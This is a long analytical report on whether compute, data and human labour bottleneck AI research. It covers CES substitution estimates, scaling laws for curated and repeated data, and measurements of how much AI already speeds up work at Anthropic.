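Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ implies if AI systems supply the labour and the number of chips is fixed. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress keeps speeding up when the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If labour and compute are complements, progress keeps speeding up only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

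Even in the Cobb-Douglas case, the condition is hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts r to a third of its value and brings all their estimates for AI below 1. Their estimate for OpenAI falls from 0.96 to 0.32.

### A ceiling on research effort

Complements put a limit on what labour can achieve alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, illustrates this with ρ at −0.2 and equal weights. With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes:

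R = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and R approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32, so no amount of labour raises R more than 32-fold. Ten times as much labour raises R 2.8-fold, a thousand times as much raises it 10-fold, and 100,000 times as much raises it 20-fold.

Davidson treats this figure as the maximum speed of software progress relative to today. That is right if λ, the exponent on research effort in Jones's equation, is 1. If λ is 0.7, the maximum is about 11 times today's speed. Progress would also slow after reaching the maximum, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer grow.

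In general, the ceiling is a^(1/ρ), so it depends on compute's weight as well as on ρ:

| ρ | σ | Ceiling if compute's weight is 1/3 | Ceiling if it is 1/2 | Ceiling if it is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | About 1,500 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | About 59,000 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | None | None | None |

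If a laboratory divides its research budget efficiently, compute's weight equals its share of that budget. A share of two-thirds lowers the ceiling in Davidson's example from 32 to 7.6. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent seven times as much on research and development compute as on salaries in 2024, a ratio that would lower the ceiling to about 2. Budget shares are only a rough guide to the weights, but equal weights may well overstate labour's importance.

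Epoch AI made the best-known case for complements in a blog post that Davidson quotes. It argued that labour and capital are complements in much of the economy, and that this should inform expectations about AI research. As an example, it cited an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that σ is 0.7 in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Other economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

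### Estimating σ from laboratories' spending

Factories are a poor model for AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest combination of labour and compute for the research it wants to do. In that case, the formula implies:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is 0, a company keeps the same amount of compute per employee and spends half as much on it. If σ is 1, it doubles compute per employee and spends the same as before. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute doubles relative to wages. Economists can therefore estimate σ from how much compute per employee changes when the price of compute changes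 relative to wages.

The two economists took headcounts from the data company PitchBook and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They allowed for permanent differences between the companies and assumed that AI had not yet contributed any research labour.

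In the first version of the formula, K is the amount of compute, measured in ordinary units. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour appear to be strong substitutes.

The second version assumes that a useful experiment has to be larger when the largest models are larger. It replaces K with the number of "frontier experiments" a company can afford:

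E = x × K/T

T is the compute used for training models, and x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If experiment compute equals training compute, the company has enough compute for one full-size experiment. If runs a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 experiments. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour strict complements.

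Both estimates reflect the same rise in compute's share of spending. In the first version, compute was getting cheaper, so its share would rise only if it were a good substitute for researchers. In the second, experiments were getting more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the share would rise if researchers couldn't easily replace experiments.

The regression doesn't directly show whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first version. If it were correct, accounting for training compute shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes the result completely. In an earlier online draft of the study, they said they would choose the second version if they had to. They also warned that this reasoning is not conclusive, since adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both versions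 are wrong.

### Weak data and unusual costs

The study's weakest data are for experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu assume it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier experiments in their data therefore changes only if x does, so the second estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

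One critic calculated that the authors' method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company reportedly spent $1 billion in 2024 alone. The authors replied that this kind of error doesn't affect σ as long as its size is unrelated to wages and compute prices, but agreed that it should make readers less confident in the result.

Another problem is that the study estimates labour costs from salaries, which it assumes make up 40% of total pay. The exact percentage doesn't matter if it stays constant, but critics pointed out that employees now receive much of their pay in shares, which are worth hundreds of times as much as in 2017. If shares became a larger part of pay, the study understates how fast labour costs rose.

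Wages may not be the main cost of hiring. A company that doubles its staff in a year needs managers and experienced colleagues to train the newcomers. Companies also get bulk discounts on chips, or obtain them through deals such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, yet the company spends more on chips. If those guesses are right, Anthropic isn't choosing the cheapest combination at market prices, although the method assumes that companies do. The authors accepted that such costs could bias σ, especially if they changed over time, and suggested including the previous year's headcount in the regression to partly correct for this.

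There are also only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the authors list this as a limitation. Their checks with different data and methods gave these estimates of σ:

| Data or method | Ordinary compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
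| Using local wage levels to correct for two-way causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusting the price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The adjusted price accounts for better software, which lets researchers run more experiments with the same compute. The effective price of compute therefore fell faster than chip prices. If efficiency doubled every eight months, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results "qualitatively similar", but an estimate below 1 makes labour and compute weak complements. With a standard error of 0.10, the estimate is also consistent with the Cobb-Douglas case. Taken at face value, it would put the ceiling at about 330 with equal weights.

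Both economists are also among the authors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Cunningham and colleagues call the study's findings inconclusive.

### Why compute may be less of a limit

Davidson accepts that compute could eventually limit progress but expects it to be a weaker limit than in manufacturing. One of his objections is that economic studies typically cover situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of only about two, and very different values of ρ give almost the same result over that range. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort 1.41-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case and 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4. But adding more labour alone can never raise research effort more than 5.7-fold if ρ is −0.4, whereas the Cobb-Douglas formula sets no limit.

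Most estimates also cover short periods, and studies of longer periods find that labour can replace capital more easily. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because firms develop new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A laboratory that suddenly gained many AI workers might have little use for them at first, then reorganise its research around them. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could make that change in days or weeks.

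The economic data also describe having more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers on what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast, already slightly above the ceiling of 5.7, although guesses from eight people are weak evidence.

Davidson thinks it is implausible that the maximum speed of AI progress is less than 10 times today's, and somewhat implausible that it is less than 30 times. He bases this on conversations with researchers about what they could do with nearly unlimited labour. They could improve every part of the software, design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. Manufacturers have few comparable options, since a washing-machine factory can't learn much from making tiny washing machines.

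He adds that a single way of improving AI without much compute would be enough to avoid the limit. For example, researchers might improve the software that lets a model use tools, or find a better way to produce training data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists approaches that rely less on compute, and algorithmic progress that requires no experiments.

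Small experiments can probably replace large ones better in some kinds of research than in others. They work fairly well for data curation, but less well for designs like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Compute may therefore limit some improvements much more than others. AI systems doing research could also loosen the limit if they were better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would raise x in the formula for frontier experiments.

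Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. At those values, a thousand times as much labour would increase research effort between 10-fold and 32-fold. The choice of ρ matters much more with 100,000 times as much labour, which would increase research effort between 20-fold and 316-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will increase 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

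### A company with slower staff

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the idea of a low ceiling by imagining a company with the same resources as OpenAI but less capable staff. They think a tenth as fast, and the best researcher among them is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guesses that this company would progress about a tenth as fast as OpenAI. If so, he argues, a company whose staff were ten times as fast as OpenAI's, and all as good as its best researchers, should progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if extra ability stopped helping just above the level of OpenAI's current staff.

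The CES formula lacks this symmetry. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, cutting labour to 1/33 of today's level makes research about ten times slower, but multiplying it by 33 makes research only 3.3 times faster. A defender of the formula can therefore accept Greenblatt's guess about the slow company and reject his conclusion about the fast one, but only if labour and compute are close to balanced in today's laboratories.

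Davidson thinks there is evidence that neither researchers nor compute is in surplus, since labs pay very high salaries for the best researchers and researchers keep asking for more compute. But a strict version of the formula implies that the slow company would already have more compute than it could use, which Davidson doubts because even slow researchers could use extra chips to search automatically through many designs. He thinks the thought experiment is probably the strongest argument against the frontier-experiment version of the formula, though not a decisive one.

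Greenblatt also makes a historical argument. He estimates that compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were in balance today with ρ at −0.4, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by only about 1%, which seems far too low. The formula also predicts that laboratories would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but the share has grown.

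Davidson found this a persuasive argument against the simple formula, and it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2 if K is ordinary compute. The argument is weaker against the version with frontier experiments. The largest training runs have grown along with total compute, so the number of frontier experiments a laboratory can run has changed much less than its compute. Laboratories would also have to spend more on compute just to keep that number from falling.

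### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Another weakness of the CES formula became more prominent in the debate in 2026. The formula describes how much research a given amount of labour and compute can produce at one moment, but it leaves out how the results of that research later make both inputs more productive.

If better methods make software ten times as efficient, researchers can use the same chips to run ten times as many AI workers of a given ability and train ten times as many test models of a given capability. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, a tenfold increase in workers alone would raise research effort 2.8-fold. If experiments also increased tenfold, research effort would too, whatever the value of ρ. If both kept growing this way, there would be no fixed ceiling, and progress would keep speeding up whenever r was above 1, even if labour and compute were complements.

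Whitfill and Wu agreed with this argument, provided that the same advances make both AI workers and experiments more efficient. That is uncertain, because running AI workers means using a finished model, while many experiments involve training new ones. If the two are complements and their efficiency improves at different rates, the slower improvement limits research effort.

The argument is also weaker if experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. Better software makes the largest run and the experiments equally more efficient, so an experiment that needs 1% of the largest run's compute will still need 1%. A laboratory could instead stop making its largest models more capable and study models at that level with less and less compute. But this might work only for a while if the methods it found stopped helping in more capable models.

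Davidson doubts that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Over the past decade, those runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer such experiments. He argues that if this had strictly limited progress in algorithms, progress should have slowed. This evidence is weaker for a single laboratory, whose compute may have grown as fast as its largest runs.

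Even if software multiplies both inputs, progress may not speed up in proportion. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling everything in a factory at least doubles its output, but a second research team may only repeat the first team's work. In Jones's equation, λ accounts for this duplication separately from any shortage of compute.

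The amount of compute can also grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also model an economy in which automation raises output and some of that output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Unlike an acceleration on existing chips, this growth would depend on how fast the rest of the economy could expand.

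### Measuring substitution directly

Some newer models still don't account for limits on experiments. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves those limits to future work.

Randomised experiments like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed would avoid the problem of working backwards from prices, but they would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

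Even accurate answers about doubling the staff would be little help in estimating the ceiling, because the Cobb-Douglas formula and one with ρ at −0.4 predict nearly the same result for a doubling. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an experiment with AI agents as the labour, which could vary the amount of labour much more. With a thousand times as much labour, fixed compute and equal weights, research effort would rise 32-fold under Cobb-Douglas but only about 5-fold if ρ were −0.4.

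## How can curated data be written into a model of progress?

The main forecasting models have no separate term for data, and count gains from better text or more training tasks as software progress. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI affects the economy, explicitly leaves out the availability and quality of data.

Measuring only the total improvement in software causes little trouble while data and methods improve together. But suppose software improves threefold a year, and half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from data. If data stopped improving, software would improve only about 1.7-fold a year, but a forecaster who had measured only the total would still expect threefold. To predict the slowdown, the forecaster needs an equation for data. It can represent curation as a multiplier on the amount of text, text as a limited stock that developers reuse, or data as something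 people produce with time and money.

### A multiplier for quality

The simplest change is to add a quality factor q to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(qD)ᵝ

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The value of a token relative to one from some reference text is q, so a token worth four reference tokens has a q of 4. The exponent β measures how strongly loss responds to more data. It is unrelated to the β in Jones's equation, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

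*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives two values of β for the Chinchilla experiments, 0.28 from the original paper and 0.37 from a later reanalysis. Quadrupling q cuts the data term by about 40% if β is 0.37 (4^(−0.37) ≈ 0.60) and by 32% if β is 0.28. The other two terms stay the same, so the total loss falls by a smaller percentage.

In this formula, q is also a compute efficiency gain. If each token is worth q reference tokens, a developer can reach the same loss with the same model using 1/q as many tokens, and so 1/q of the compute. Patel and Han measured a twelvefold gain from six years of curation, which would correspond to a q of 12 if it applied to loss as well as to test scores.

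In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) fitted a similar formula to small models trained on deliberately damaged text. They used 100 million to 10 billion tokens of web text and, in up to half of the samples, replaced half the tokens with random ones. Their data term is B/(D^β × Q^γ), where D is the amount of data and Q is the share of undamaged samples. They estimated β at 0.396 and γ at 0.401. The value of the text depends on γ divided by β, which is about 1, so a collection with half its samples damaged is worth about half as much as a clean one of the same size. They conclude that models tolerate moderate damage well because γ is below 1, but this leaves out β. In English-to-German translation the ratio was about 0.7, so a collection with half its samples damaged was worth about 62% as much as a clean one.

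Random tokens poorly represent differences in quality between real texts, such as a textbook and an advertisement. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, instead calculated q from two properties of real and model-written text. The first is its diversity, measured by how little a compression program can shrink it, and the second is how easily a chatbot can predict it. They fitted the formula to the scores of more than 200 models on eight reasoning tests. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true scores, and the fitted value of β was 0.368.

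In the fit, less diverse text has a higher q. Taken literally, the formula would favour endless copies of one page, so it can be trusted only for text similar to that used in the experiments. The models were also trained for about 10 to 48 passes over their text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of quality from that of repetition.

A single multiplier has other limits. Chang and colleagues found that data quality mattered most in models with up to 500 million parameters, which fits the evidence that larger models benefit less from strict filters. A constant q misses this pattern because it gives the same efficiency gain at every scale. It also assumes that curation leaves β unchanged. According to *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026), early experiments with noisy data supported that assumption, but later ones showed that text of different quality scales differently. A filter can also help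 a lot with school science and hardly at all with everyday language, so a forecaster may need a separate q for each skill.

### Text as a limited stock

The quality formula also assumes that a developer can always find more text of the same kind. When fresh text runs out, the alternative is to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed the best-known formula for this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). It replaces D with an effective amount of data:

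D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant R* determines how quickly repeated text loses its value. If R* is 15, four passes over the text are worth 3.7 times as much as one pass, and 40 passes are worth 14.9 times as much. The value never exceeds 16 times that of one pass, however many passes are made.

In this formula, another pass never does harm. In practice, too many passes can make a model worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, making up to 16 passes. They counted repeated tokens as fresh ones and added a penalty for overfitting:

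L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/[U × (1 + R)]ᵝ + P × R × N/U

The penalty is larger for bigger models and smaller collections of text. To test the new formula, the team used different formulas to choose model sizes and numbers of passes over the text, then trained the resulting models with the same text and compute. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the approach of Muennighoff and colleagues gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. A more detailed version of the new formula gave one with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which predicted unseen text better.

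P also depends on the training method. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut P by about 70%, although it made models slightly worse when they saw each token only once. A better method can therefore get more useful training out of the same text, and a forecast that treats data and methods as independent would leave out this effect.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. In a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. With more passes the value fell, and in about a quarter of the cases they could compare, the model ended up worse than if it had stopped after one. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, when the number of passes reached about:

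2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D here includes the repeats. The formula gives about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10.6 at 300.

Chai and Xiong also explain why earlier studies disagreed about larger models. With a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. Repeating one block of text several times before moving to the next gave worse results than spreading the repeats out.

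*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) keeps the ceiling on effective data but lets it vary. In its fit, R* falls as models get larger and as fresh text per parameter increases. Chai and Xiong found instead that R* rises with fresh text per parameter. They suggest the results differ because Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a repeated token from a fitted formula, where small errors in the loss can greatly change the answer.

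The two formulas disagree widely at the scale of real models. The K2 Team's conventional 32-billion-parameter model trained on nearly 700 tokens per parameter. If those tokens had come from 13 passes over the same text, the run would be worth one pass over about seven times as much fresh text under Chai and Xiong's formula, but at most about 1.5 times as much under Qin and colleagues' formula. Both estimates extrapolate from models with at most 600 million parameters. The direct measurements seem more reliable within the range tested, but neither formula is a safe guide to a frontier model.

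A model of progress also has to consider quality and repetition together, because stricter filtering leaves less text, which the AI model then sees more often. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts web text into six groups by quality. In its formula, each group adds information in proportion to its size and quality, with diminishing returns as the model sees it again. Fitted to 27 training runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, the formula predicted results for models of up to 7 billion with an average error of 0.15%. For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the best mix found took half its tokens from the top 5% of the text and nearly all the rest from the next 15%. A mix with 80% from the top group meant that the model saw that text about 16 times. In another test, a model trained this way fell behind one that had seen the top group about 10 times.

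### How much human text is there?

A forecaster who uses a formula with a limited stock needs a value for U. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and the value of repetition. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

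That period has begun, but the largest K2 model, from 2026, trained on only 17 trillion tokens. Laboratories that keep their data secret may use more. In 2024 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while the data used for training was tripling each year. At that rate, a developer would go from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in less than three years. Moving from the lower end of the interval to the upper end, which is ten times larger, would shift the date by only about two years.

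The stock of good text is much smaller than the public web. Liu and colleagues started with 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-copies. The strict *DataComp-LM* filter also leaves just under 4 trillion, from a much larger pool. A developer could therefore run short of the best text long before using up the public web, and the formulas for repetition would apply earlier than the headline estimate suggests.

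Synthetic data can extend the stock of data, but the amount is uncertain. Qin and colleagues tested both paraphrases and repetition. For a model with 50 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their formula implies that paraphrases could add at most about 18 times the original text, and repetition about 11 times. At 600 million parameters, the limits are about 0.7 times for paraphrases and about four times for repetition. Extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, the formula gives a limit of about 3% of the original text for paraphrases.

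These results come from one small rewriting model with 1.7 billion parameters. A stronger model might add knowledge or reasoning that the source text lacks, and then the source would no longer set the upper limit. A program that checks solutions can also add correct examples that nobody had written down. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects data for the largest training runs of 2030 to be hard to find, but thinks synthetic data, together with images, video and sound, should be enough.

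### Data that people produce

Developers don't have to find post-training data, because they can pay people to make it. Forecasters have no standard equation for this, but a simple one would start with money buying tasks:

T = M/p

M is spending in a field such as law, p is the price of a usable task, and T is the number of tasks. The price includes the experts' hours, reviews and rejected work. Practice then reduces the model's failure rate F on new tasks in the field, with diminishing returns:

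F = F₀ × (1 + X/k)^(−d)

F₀ is the failure rate before training, and k and d determine how quickly the gains slow down. X is the number of tasks in the field, plus tasks from other fields, each multiplied by a transfer factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model fails 60% of legal tasks at the start, k is 1,000 and d is 0.3. If a laboratory spends $10 million on 10,000 legal tasks, the failure rate falls to 29%. If it buys 10,000 mathematics tasks instead and the transfer factor is 0.05, these count as 500 legal tasks, and the failure rate falls only to 53%. With a transfer factor of 0.5, the failure rate falls to 35%. A forecaster who doesn't know how well skills transfer can't tell whether a laboratory needs many lawyers or only a few.

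Real transfer probably also depends on the model. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) cites work showing that pretraining in effect multiplies the data used for later training. The multiplier depends on the model's size and on how similar the pretraining data is to the later data. The same thousand legal tasks could therefore improve a model more if it was pretrained on more legal text.

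Published results are too sparse to fit such an equation. In the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, training on 1,000 customer-support tasks cut the failure rate on new tasks from 74.6% to 63.2%. With d at 0.3, that result implies a failure rate of 39% after 10,000 tasks. With d at 0.1, the same result implies 51%. A proper fit would need several measurements:

- the money and expert hours behind each task that passes review;
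- the failure rate after training on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks from the same source, with the amount of training compute held fixed;
- the change in failure rates in other fields after each of these runs;
- the rate at which tasks become too easy to be useful, for models of different strength.

Compute has to stay fixed because more attempts at each task can partly make up for having fewer tasks. The last measurement matters because the stock of useful tasks shrinks as models improve, so some spending only replaces tasks that are no longer useful.

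Laboratories could run these experiments, but outsiders don't even know how much the laboratories spend on data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports guesses that about 20% of compute goes to generating data. That would mean each company spends billions of dollars generating data, on top of what it pays suppliers.

### If spending doubles

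Extra spending has different effects under the three approaches. The examples below use a β of 0.37, an R* of 15 and the invented figures for legal tasks.

| Approach | What twice the money buys | Example | What limits the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality multiplier | More work on extracting and filtering text | If q doubles, the data term falls by 23% | The best filter for the available text |
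| Limited stock | Twice as many passes | From 4 to 8 passes, the data term falls by 19%; from 32 to 64, by 4% | The ceiling on repeated text, or overfitting |
| Produced tasks | Twice as many tasks, if the price stays the same | The failure rate falls from 29% to 24% | Diminishing returns in each field, and tasks that become too easy |

The example for quality is optimistic because the formula doesn't connect q to spending. Once curators have found a good filter, doubling their spending may improve q only slightly. The effect of doubling the number of passes is easy to predict, but it also doubles the training compute. There is no fixed limit on the number of tasks a laboratory can buy, since it can move on to new fields and harder work, but if experts are scarce, extra demand may raise the price of tasks instead of the number supplied.

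Pretraining fits a combination of the quality multiplier and the limited stock, because developers collect most of the text. Commissioning that much new writing would cost far too much. Post-training fits the equation for produced tasks, because even a few thousand good examples can change what a model does. Synthetic pretraining text falls in between, because developers produce it with compute but often base it on a limited stock of human writing.

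Combining the equations in one forecast is harder, because the pretraining formulas predict loss while the task formula predicts success at a particular kind of work. Converting both to effective compute would require knowing how much extra pretraining would improve legal skill as much as training on 10,000 legal tasks. When Davidson and colleagues made that kind of comparison for InstructGPT, the result depended heavily on which test they used.

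## What changes when AI does part of the human work?

Forecasters based their equations for research effort on a world in which people did nearly all the research. At Anthropic, AI now writes most of the code and leads about a quarter of research and development. The company's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before. That is a much smaller speedup than you would expect from AI's share of the code, mostly because people still have to do some of the work and wait for experiments.

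### Anthropic's automation figures

Anthropic's S-1 filing reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, its engineers contributed an average of over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Much of this growth was recent. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much as before 2025.

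Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research and development as a whole. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 broader and narrower types. Claude then investigated how much AI took part in each type, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the results on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

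By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. When AI leads, it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, which is a different measure from its share of the code.

The obvious weakness is that Anthropic's own model did the rating. The sample also misses work that left no written record, such as a conversation that changed the direction of a project.

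### How much faster do people work?

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up human work. In early 2025, METR measured it in a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers were about 20% slower with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

A later METR trial found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (February 2026) warned that the true effect was probably larger, because the trial lacked the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably also the developers keenest to use AI. Participants' pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour.

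Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In an April 2026 survey, they estimated on average that AI made coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Survey answers like these may be too high, as the first trial shows. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate, from around the middle of the year, was 1.7 times for all AI research labour, including work that AI helps with less than coding.

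Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, used the eightfold rise in code to estimate the rise in research output. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI did not speed up the other half. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, research output then rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8. The estimate barely changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly.

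The result changes more if the new code is worth less than the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, and correcting for the extra lines lowers the result to about 2.1. Staff may also write tools and tests they would have skipped before. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

| Estimate | What it measures | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
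| METR's early 2025 trial | Open-source developers' speed | About 20% slower |
| METR's later trial | Open-source developers' speed | 1.04× to 1.2×, probably too low |
| Anthropic's April 2026 survey | Coding speed, as staff judged it | 4× |
| Greenblatt, mid-2026 | All AI research labour | 1.7× |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Researchers' output at Anthropic | About 2.5× |

### Why a large share of code can mean a small speed-up

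Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day writing code, two deciding what to test and two studying results. AI then writes 95% of the code, and the researcher spends one hour instructing it, checking its work and writing the rest. The same work now takes five hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.6 times. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure the time spent checking it or the four hours spent on other work.

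Anthropic's index is closer to what a forecaster needs, because it includes work other than coding. But the 26% can't be converted directly into a speed-up, because a task that Claude leads still takes some of a supervisor's time, and a task on which it only collaborates may already go much faster.

The conversion is simple only in an idealised case. Let f be the share of working time that AI takes over completely. If automated tasks take no time, people move to the tasks that remain, and nobody can skip any of those, then:

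labour speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

With half the work automated, people can put twice as much time into the other half, so effective labour doubles. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. The last few tasks matter most, because going from 90% to 99% automation raises the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times.

Research output rises by less than research labour does, because output also depends on experiment compute. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with a labour exponent of 0.25, doubling labour raises output by a factor of 2^0.25, or 19%. The right exponent depends on the kind of extra labour. Doubling the number of researchers produces a lot of duplicated work, which suggests a low exponent. Making each researcher twice as fast avoids much of this duplication, and Greenblatt has suggested an exponent of about 0.55 for this case.

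| Share of work automated | Labour speed-up | Research output, exponent 0.25 | Research output, exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3× | 1.07× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.19× | 1.5× |
| 90% | 10× | 1.8× | 3.5× |
| 99% | 100× | 3.2× | 13× |

Compute is fixed in all of these examples. If labour and compute are complements, research output also has a ceiling.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes in its December 2025 form, repeats a loop of calculations:

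1. Add up the coding labour of human programmers and AI agents. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute.
2. Combine coding labour with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, the rate at which the laboratory gets through experiments. The formula treats the two as slight complements, with ρ at about −0.15.
3. Multiply throughput by research taste to get research effort. The taste of the AI systems also improves with effective compute.
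4. Calculate how much this effort improves software, allowing for ideas that get harder to find.
5. Multiply software efficiency by training compute to get the new effective compute, and return to the first step.

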